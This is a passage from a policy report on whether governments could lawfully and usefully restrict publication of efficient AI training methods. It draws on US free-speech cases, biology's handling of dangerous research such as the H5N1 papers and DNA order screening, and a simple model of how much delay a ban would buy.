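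The government tested this idea in court in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and had written an article explaining it. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to print the technical parts. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would restrict the magazine's rights for a while, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

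Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think readers could build one from it. The argument for restricting papers on training methods is similar, since a small group that reads them can skip other people's failed experiments.

The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the government can make a private citizen's ideas secret.

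The case is the strongest American precedent for a publication ban, but it would be hard to extend to algorithms. Warren relied on a statute that specifically authorised court orders against revealing nuclear data, and there is no such statute for AI. The design of a hydrogen bomb also has few peaceful uses, whereas a better training method has many. Finally, the secret concerned an existing weapon whose effects were well known, while a court asked to suppress a training method would have to consider a model that nobody had yet built.

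### Patent secrecy and voluntary review of cryptography

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. The Act also allows inventors who comply to claim compensation. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many of them on government-funded inventions.

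Secrecy orders can cover algorithms, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. AI researchers usually post their papers without waiting for a patent, and an order cannot make published work secret again. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an identification method by three Israeli cryptographers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. They had already lectured on it in several countries, and the government withdrew the order soon after they protested.

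Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear physics is, because it consists of algorithms that anyone with a computer can run. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, grew worried about academic research in the field. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review as a compromise. Authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse.

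Some researchers submitted papers, and open research on cryptography kept growing. The weakness of the arrangement became clear in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new encryption methods. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist who was not bound by the voluntary arrangement, and he posted it on the internet.

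### *Bernstein*, *Junger* and source code

The government had more control over encryption software, which it treated as a weapon under export law until 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, it said the paper did not need one but the program still did.

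In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. It also held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained this speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to court review. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, so it is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

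Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code. It also held that the government has more freedom to regulate code than ordinary speech, because code makes a computer do something. The government would still have to show that the harms were real and that the restriction would directly reduce them. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules, so Junger did not win a final judgment against the licensing system.

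These cases suggest that an American ban would have the best chance of surviving in court if it covered only working training code. Such a narrow ban would also be easier to evade, because a capable engineer or an AI model can often rewrite the code from a good description. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects model weights, since people cannot read and learn from them as they can from source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

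### What the government would have to show

A "prior restraint" is an order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

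A paper on efficient training would usually fail that test. Before anyone comes to harm, somebody has to read the paper, obtain enough chips, make the method work, train a dangerous model and use it successfully. That could take years, and safeguards might stop the person at any stage. The government would have a much better case if it could prove that a method would let people train a model with a known, catastrophic capability on chips they already own, and that no defence would be ready in time. It would still have to show that the method was not already circulating abroad.

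The government could avoid a prior restraint by letting people publish and prosecuting them later. But a law against publishing particular ideas would still restrict speech based on its content. Courts normally uphold such laws only if they serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, so the government would have to explain why export controls on chips, security at AI companies or preparations for an attack would not be enough. In 1999, Congress made it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to help with a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to commit one. Almost no one who publishes a machine-learning paper would meet that condition.

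The government has more room when it restricts particular people, or when it pays for the research:

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Nobody | Lawful if officials do not coerce authors |
| Secrecy agreements | Employees and contractors who see government secrets | Strong. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer |
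| Review as a condition of funding | Researchers who accept the money | Uncertain. In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991) a federal court struck down a rule that required approval before publishing early results on an artificial heart |
| Licences for working training code | Anyone who wants to post it | Uncertain. *Junger* allows some regulation, but the government would need evidence of real harm |
| A ban on papers about training methods | Everyone | Very weak without proof of a grave and imminent danger |

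A licensing system would also need fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and made the censor responsible for going to court. A law that copied the wording of Article VIII would probably fail on these grounds, because researchers would have no right of appeal. The government also could not avoid the First Amendment by signing a treaty. Four justices wrote in the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution's limits.

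These obstacles are specific to the United States. Other democracies also protect scientific expression, but many let governments restrict it when the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim. China could restrict its researchers with far less legal difficulty. If the United States negotiated a mutual ban, it might therefore be the party least able to carry it out.

### How far the analogy with export controls goes

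Supporters of restriction can reasonably point out that export controls already limit the sharing of knowledge. An American chip designer cannot freely share certain designs with a Chinese company, and few people regard this as censorship. These controls also show that a restriction can be worth having even if some knowledge gets out, since a delay of a few years may be enough for the government.

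Export controls deny something to particular countries, companies or users and leave it available to everyone else. If the Commerce Department makes a mistake, it can drop the licence requirement, as it did for Anthropic's trusted partners after two weeks. A publication ban denies the knowledge to everyone who doesn't already have it, including American universities and the people who would build defences. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when it allowed Congress to forbid people from giving expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups but stressed that people remained free to speak independently on the same subjects.

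Requiring AI companies to get a licence before sharing secret training methods with a Chinese partner or a foreign employee would be a closer equivalent to export controls. Commerce could probably impose this requirement under existing law. It could start with a category of the control list reserved for temporary controls, which Mondaq's analysis suggests it might use for AI models. The requirement might slow a covert project run by a foreign state, which could otherwise obtain methods through partnerships and recruitment, but it would not affect a small group that learns from public papers. It would also make it harder for American companies to employ foreign researchers, some of whom might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

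## How biology handles publication of dangerous research

Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether to publish dangerous findings, and their decisions show how restrictions work in practice. Much of the argument concerns "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The best-documented case involves research on bird flu.

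### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 the H5N1 strain of avian influenza was devastating bird populations. It had infected only a few people, but more than half of them had died. They had probably caught it from birds, since the virus did not spread from person to person, and some respected virologists thought it never could.

Two research groups tested that belief with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for human influenza. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the milder virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

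US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on such research, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, add that it worried about accidents, because full papers might prompt more laboratories to work with the viruses.

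The board could advise the journals but had no legal authority over them, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The journals held the papers back anyway. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

On 29 and 30 March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

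### Why redaction failed

Redaction failed mainly because nobody had a way to deliver the missing details to the people who needed them, not because anyone defied the board. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the board meant certain authorised researchers to receive the full methods. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and what would happen if a recipient passed the details on. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly influenza researchers, who concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. American law made this harder, because results that go only to selected readers can lose their exemption from export controls.

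The details were also useful to defenders. Health agencies were already looking for dangerous changes in wild H5N1, and with a list of the mutations they would know which ones to look for. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that Fouchier wanted affected countries to "act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks" if they found the mutations. Critics doubted that surveillance in those countries was fast or thorough enough to use the list. The board nevertheless gave weight to this benefit in March, according to NIH.

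The results were also partly public already, because Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the paper. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that his mutations all existed in natural flu strains, though not all in the same one. A capable virologist who knew that the experiment had worked could have looked for the combination.

Finally, the research looked less dangerous on a second review. Kawaoka stressed that his virus had not killed any ferrets, and the revised manuscripts clarified what each virus could do. NIH says the board also considered security information and unpublished data on the spread of the disease. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to favour publication.

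CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that the board still wanted the paper to leave out some information that Fouchier had presented in person. Leaving it out was easier to arrange because the information had never been in the manuscript and nobody had to devise a system for sharing it.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch authorities also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the manuscript to an American journal, because they treated it as technology that could help someone make a biological weapon. He first threatened to publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in April 2012, before *Science* published the paper.

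Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that the licence had been necessary. The European rules exempt basic scientific research, but the court held that these experiments had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a government may demand a licence for a scientific paper.

The Dutch requirement was compulsory, unlike the American board's advice, but it led to no cuts in the published paper. It shows that a democratic government can make a scientist ask permission to publish unclassified research, at least when the work involves a listed pathogen. Officials reviewing a paper on cheaper AI training would have no comparable list.

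### Asilomar, the journal editors, botulinum and horsepox

Scientists can also restrict experiments instead of papers. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions that matched the risk and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. They did not withhold any findings. NIH turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace those guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards.

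In February 2003, after the anthrax attacks of 2001, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals said in a joint statement that they would sometimes ask authors to change a paper, or refuse to publish it, if its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society. The statement didn't list forbidden topics or withhold any particular result. Each editor would decide which papers to change or refuse, and an author rejected by one journal could try another.

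The botulinum case of 2013 comes closest to successful redaction. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health had found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in a sample from a sick baby. No existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. After consulting federal agencies, the researchers and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public.

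This restriction had three advantages over the one on H5N1. The dangerous detail was a single sequence, doctors could learn about the toxin without it, and everyone understood what would make the sequence safer to release. But the danger turned out to be smaller than the researchers had feared, and delaying the sequence's release made this harder for outsiders to discover.

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta withheld nothing when they published their work on horsepox, an extinct virus that they had rebuilt from pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier for about $100,000. They hoped to use it in a vaccine. Critics argued that the work could help someone recreate smallpox, a close relative that has killed hundreds of millions of people. Other journals turned the paper down, but it needed only one to accept it. A committee at *PLOS ONE* decided that the benefits outweighed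 the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018. The restraint over GPT-2 similarly ended once one laboratory was willing to break it.

### From reviewing papers to reviewing grants

The H5N1 papers reached the board after the experiments were over. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that an expert panel had earlier looked at the safety precautions for such work, but the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface". American policy then moved the main decision earlier, to when scientists apply for government money.

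The first such policy, from March 2012, listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of result, such as making an agent spread more easily. A project needed closer review if it involved both a listed agent and a listed result. Officials therefore had 105 combinations to look for, including H5N1 spreading through the air.

In 2013 the US health department added stricter conditions for funding H5N1 research. Epstein thinks the most important was that a laboratory could make a virus only if nature might produce it too, because otherwise scientists would be creating a danger in order to study it. Another condition was that the researchers expected to share their findings widely, so the government would usually have reason not to fund an experiment whose results would be too dangerous to share. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would instead restrict publication while allowing the research to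 continue.

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading between mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security. New review rules replaced the pause in 2017.

A May 2024 policy combined the earlier systems. It kept one category for dual-use research of concern and created a stricter one for work that might produce pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Officials had to find that the benefits of the riskier research justified the danger. Epstein criticises the policy for dropping the condition that the pathogen might arise naturally, and notes that it still covered only government-funded research.

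The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace the policy and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. It bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could have serious consequences for society (United States Government, 2026). The list of results resembles the one from 2012 and includes making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers the kind of work Fouchier and Kawaoka did.

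The biggest change is that the policy applies to all biological agents, not only listed ones. The lead scientist must certify in writing whether a project might produce one of the seven results. If it might, a new independent body reviews the risks and the plan for avoiding them, normally within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The suspensions from 2025 continue until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review process. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's effective date.

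Abandoning the list has made it harder to tell which research is restricted. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could prove too permissive or too strict. Of the 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Wain-Hobson sees an advantage in flexible review, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

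The policy has few rules about publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took. Journals "should consider" special procedures for potentially dangerous papers but don't have to adopt any. An approved project's safety plan can include warning a publisher before submitting a manuscript. The government also gives institutions a general instruction to avoid releasing information that endangers national security, but otherwise it relies on stopping the experiment so that there is no dangerous paper to publish.

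The ban also does not cover most purely computational research. A scientist may use software to design a new pathogen, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a restricted list. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a new group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology. This is a poor precedent for restricting AI algorithms, because even in the field where officials worry most about misuse, they chose to control physical experiments and only monitor computational work.

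### The warning about mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to stop one line of research long before it could produce anything dangerous. The molecules of living things have a consistent handedness, as a left glove does. A mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that it could spread widely because few predators could digest it. They thought making one was at least a decade away, but recommended that scientists not try and that funders not support attempts.

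The group, which included researchers who had hoped to create mirror cells, published its reasons and a technical report of about 300 pages. Bostrom describes drawing attention to a danger as one kind of hazard, and the publications did that, but people probably wouldn't have given up the goal without an explanation. The July 2026 policy treats making mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and denies it federal money.

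The mirror-life case shows that experts can agree on a limit before anyone crosses it. But they had a specific product to rule out, and could let useful work on individual mirror molecules continue. An AI researcher who cuts the compute needed for training by 20% isn't working towards one recognisable product. The closest AI equivalent to the limit on mirror life is a ban on building superintelligence.

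### Giving vetted readers the details

In October 2025, *Science* tried something close to what the H5N1 board had wanted. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues had used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and found that the software DNA suppliers use to detect dangerous orders missed some of the new versions. They did not make the proteins or show that any would work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

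Anyone can read the paper, but some of the data and code are available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and why they need the material, and agree to conditions on its use. More hazardous files have stricter requirements. The organisers also made plans to release material later if the danger declines.

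This arrangement solves the main practical problem of 2012, because the authors and journal set up the access system before publication. It also suits the study, because most readers need to know only the finding and that suppliers have fixed the weakness, while a fairly small number of specialists need the redesigned sequences. With a paper on efficient AI training, most of the roughly 70,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues counted in the wider field could have a legitimate use for the details. An organisation could hardly vet them all and prevent leaks, and many would want to build on the method in their own published work.

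In early 2026 researchers proposed graded access for biological data, also in *Science*. AI models learn about viruses from data on how genetic changes affect traits such as transmissibility, and these data could help someone design a dangerous virus. The proposal would sort datasets into levels, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would remain open, and vetting would be required only for the small part that could give a model the most dangerous capabilities. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had already excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for its genome model Evo 2.

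Graded access to data may suit AI better than a general ban on publishing algorithms, because it would make one dangerous ability harder to train without restricting other uses of the same training methods. But much of the older data is already public, and the controls would not address models whose danger comes from general reasoning or programming skill.

### How papers on efficient training differ

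Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is useful for comparing a pathogen paper with an AI paper, but it doesn't cover how a reviewer would recognise either one. The table adds that difference and three other practical ones.

| | Dangerous pathogen research | Research on efficient AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a review | A listed pathogen or a particular experimental result | A fall in costs to which hundreds of papers contribute |
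| When reviewers can act | When scientists seek funding, during the experiment or before publication | Often only before publication |
| The dangerous detail | Sometimes a sequence or a short list of mutations | Usually the central idea or working code |
| What a reader still needs | Biological materials, a laboratory and practical skill | Chips, data and engineering skill |

A single pathogen experiment can be dangerous by itself, so a reviewer can judge one proposal without knowing about the others. In AI, small compute savings that each pass review can multiply into a large one, which is also a problem for the draft treaties. Reviewers who looked at the trend instead would have to restrict papers that contain no dangerous result. The 2026 biology policy moved slightly towards this problem when it dropped its list of agents, and the main complaint is already that the boundary is uncertain,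 although biologists still have seven results to check for.

Reviewers also have more chances to intervene in biology. A virologist usually needs a grant, approval from a safety committee, and a laboratory with special ventilation and locked doors. By contrast, nine of the 36 AI innovations that Barnett studied needed almost no computing. A company can pay for such work itself without approval from an outside reviewer. The American rules on pathogens have a similar gap for private research. The new policy requires institutions with federal money to report dangerous work even when they pay for it in other ways, but it only encourages institutions without federal money to follow its procedures.

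Separating the dangerous detail from the rest of a paper was possible for the botulinum toxin but difficult for H5N1. It is rarely practical for an AI method, because the central idea is usually what readers need. The exception would be a paper that demonstrates a dangerous use of AI, such as the Microsoft study, where authors can report a weakness and restrict the examples.

A biological attacker still has a lot of work to do after dangerous research is published. Fouchier argued that terrorists would have much easier options than recreating his virus. Much laboratory skill is "tacit", meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. AI may weaken this barrier, but the evidence is mixed. Homeland Security Newswire summarises an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 trial in which language models did not help novices do laboratory work. The models often gave wrong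 advice, so a lack of tacit skill was not the novices' only problem. Newer models may give better advice. On the design side, the Hindustan Times describes an August 2026 study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria.

Training code is easier to transfer than a pathogen recipe. It runs in much the same way on any suitable computer, and a failed attempt doesn't infect the researcher. The main remaining barrier is chips, so publication matters less when governments make them hard to get. A pathogen recipe can be dangerous to publish even if the materials are scarce, since one small success may be enough to start a pandemic.

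The comparison with biology supports restricting particular AI findings, such as tested methods for making a model design pathogens, more than it supports restricting research on efficiency.

### Cheaper DNA and the screening of orders

Biology has also become cheaper, with the price of synthetic genes falling by roughly a factor of 100 between the early 2000s and the late 2010s. This made existing publications more dangerous. Scientists had published the genetic sequence of smallpox in the 1990s and the full sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, when few laboratories could have built either virus from scratch. The horsepox experiment showed how much easier it had become to build such a virus.

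Cheap DNA synthesis, like cheap AI training, raised the question of whether governments should stop engineers from publishing better methods. There is no sign that any government tried to do this for DNA synthesis. Suppliers began to check who was ordering DNA and what the sequence was for, and governments later supported these checks.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this response to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations wrote screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US health department proposed voluntary guidance later that year.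 In 2024 the White House issued a fuller framework, still worded as encouragement to suppliers.

On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced that framework with a policy that has real penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people who receive federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let scientists make DNA in their own laboratories. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

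The policy has several gaps. Private laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who worries that people could evade screening by splitting up an order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in the same article that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use. The government has also given the agency that must test the screening software a lot of work without guaranteeing it enough money.

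Supporters want Congress to close the main gap by requiring every supplier to screen orders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for this, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. Leaders of American DNA companies signed too, partly because responsible suppliers must now compete with others that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules could also spread abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to American customers.

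Order screening is a better model for AI than redacting papers. DNA suppliers resemble chip sellers and cloud companies, which can check their customers without restricting what anyone publishes. A benchtop machine that refuses unauthorised jobs resembles a chip with built-in limits on its use, and old benchtop machines pose the same problem as chips that governments have already lost track of. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want companies to withhold some information so that attackers cannot easily find out which suppliers might miss a dangerous order, which protects the screening while leaving the science open.

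An important weakness of the comparison is that requests for computing power are harder to screen than DNA orders. A DNA order specifies the sequence the customer wants, so software can compare it with known dangerous ones, but a request for 500 chips doesn't show which model the customer will train. Two training runs can look much the same from outside even if only one produces a dangerous model. Cloud companies could ask customers what they are training or inspect their code, but neither would identify a dangerous model as clearly as a sequence match identifies dangerous DNA.

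Screening has also been slow to arrive. The first American screening policy with penalties came 24 years after the poliovirus experiment, and it covers only people with federal funding. If the compute requirement for a dangerous AI system falls threefold a year, it will fall more than 200-fold in five years. Governments that want to rely on checking customers instead of restricting papers would need effective checks in place well before small clusters become dangerous.

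## Conditions that would trigger a ban

How long governments have to build such checks depends on how fast the compute requirement is falling and how far it still has to fall before a small group can meet it. If a dangerous system takes a billion times more compute than the group owns, the requirement can fall fast for years before the group can build one. A useful trigger therefore has to compare the rate of decline with the remaining gap.

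### How much time is left

Four quantities matter:

- R, the compute requirement for the dangerous capability today
- S, the compute that an unmonitored group can assemble
- g, the factor by which the requirement falls each year
- h, the factor by which S grows each year

After t years, the requirement is R ÷ gᵗ and the group has S × hᵗ. The group can train the system once these are equal, which happens when (g × h)ᵗ = R ÷ S. Taking logarithms gives:

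time left = ln(R ÷ S) ÷ (ln g + ln h)

Suppose that R is 10²⁷ FLOP and S is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what 16 H100s could perform in a year at 40% utilisation. The draft treaties would leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored. Suppose also that the group never gets more chips, so h is 1. The group then has one five-thousandth of the compute it needs. These values are assumptions, and nobody has measured R for a catastrophic capability.

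A publication restriction reduces how much progress reaches the group. If only a share k reaches it, k × ln g replaces ln g in the formula. The table compares no restriction (k = 1) with one that halves the logarithmic rate (k = 0.5).

| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | Time left, no restriction | Time left, k = 0.5 | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.8 years | 15.5 years | 7.8 years |
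| 10-fold | 3.7 years | 7.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |

The restriction doubles the time left in every row, but it gains far less time when compute requirements fall steeply. The sixtyfold estimate can be used to argue that a ban is urgent, but it also implies that this ban would gain only about two years.

Mistakes about R matter less than mistakes about g. If the dangerous system takes ten times more compute than assumed, the group needs another 2.1 years if compute requirements fall threefold a year, one year if they fall tenfold, and about seven months if they fall sixtyfold. The value of k is at least as uncertain as g. Given the AI Futures Project's leak estimates, setting k at one half is generous to an ordinary ban aimed at a covert state project, though a small criminal group might get less from leaks.

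### More chips, and papers already public

A ban on papers does not affect h. A group's compute can still grow if it smuggles chips, links several small clusters or operates in a country without monitoring. The next table shows how many years the same restriction gains as S grows.

| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | S constant | S grows 1.5-fold a year | S grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
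| 3-fold | 7.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If the group's hardware triples every year, the restriction gains little more than a year at any of these rates. It is therefore worth much more when chip controls already work.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further and suggests that halting chip production early might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. In the example, a delay that long would require much slower algorithmic progress. If the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year, it would have to be about 7 × 10³² FLOP today to stay out of reach of the 16 chips for 20 years. A chip shortage would probably slow research too, but nobody knows by how much.

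A ban also cannot recall earlier papers, so it affects only the part of the gap that remains when it starts. If compute requirements fall tenfold each year, a ban adds 3.7 years of delay if it starts now, 1.7 years if it starts in two years, and about eight months if it starts in three. With k at one half and S constant, each year of waiting shortens the eventual delay by a year.

### When a ban would be useful

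A ban can make the decisive difference only if it starts when the time left is between k × D and D years, where D is the number of years that defences need. If more than D years remain, a ban is unnecessary because defenders will be ready anyway. If less than k × D years remain, a ban cannot hold the group back until the defences are ready.

Suppose a defence takes five years to build and k is one half. A ban is then most useful when between 2.5 and 5 years remain. In the example, a government should wait almost three years if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, and start now if it falls tenfold. If it falls sixtyfold, even a ban that starts now would not provide the full five years, although a partial defence after four years could still save many lives. The right decision depends on how fast the requirement falls, which researchers cannot yet estimate precisely.

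Better monitoring of chips could also be the defence, but it may take too long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that built-in mechanisms for controlling chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. In the example, only the threefold rate leaves enough time.

### Conditions besides steepness

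The first condition is evidence that a specific capability is dangerous, because R is undefined until the capability to be prevented is specified. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argues that restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and a targeted restriction is available. It also warns that such restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. A ban on efficiency research would be especially hard to target, because the same methods train almost every kind of model.

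Danger can be shown before anyone is harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, mostly require developers to report an incident only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The paper proposes allowing earlier action when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm.

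An efficiency paper often meets two of these conditions, because its author has to be stopped before releasing it and will probably never learn who used it. But one paper is rarely likely to lead to severe harm, so the case for a ban has to rest on a tested capability and a small remaining gap.

Defences must also be weak enough for the delay to matter. If DNA suppliers already refuse an attacker's orders, the government has less reason to restrict training methods.

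The last two conditions, publication's share of the spread and the number of participating countries, both affect k. Suppose that published papers account for 60% of a group's algorithmic progress, that participating countries produce 70% of the gains from those papers, and that the ban stops 80% of what their researchers would publish. If nobody rediscovers the missing methods, the ban withholds 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the group's progress. With compute requirements falling tenfold a year, this delays the group by 1.9 years. If participating countries produce only 30% of the gains, the delay is about seven months.

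Broad participation is a long way off. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*. According to the commentary, there is some hope of an agreement because Beijing appears to describe unregulated AI as a common threat.

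### Four possible triggers

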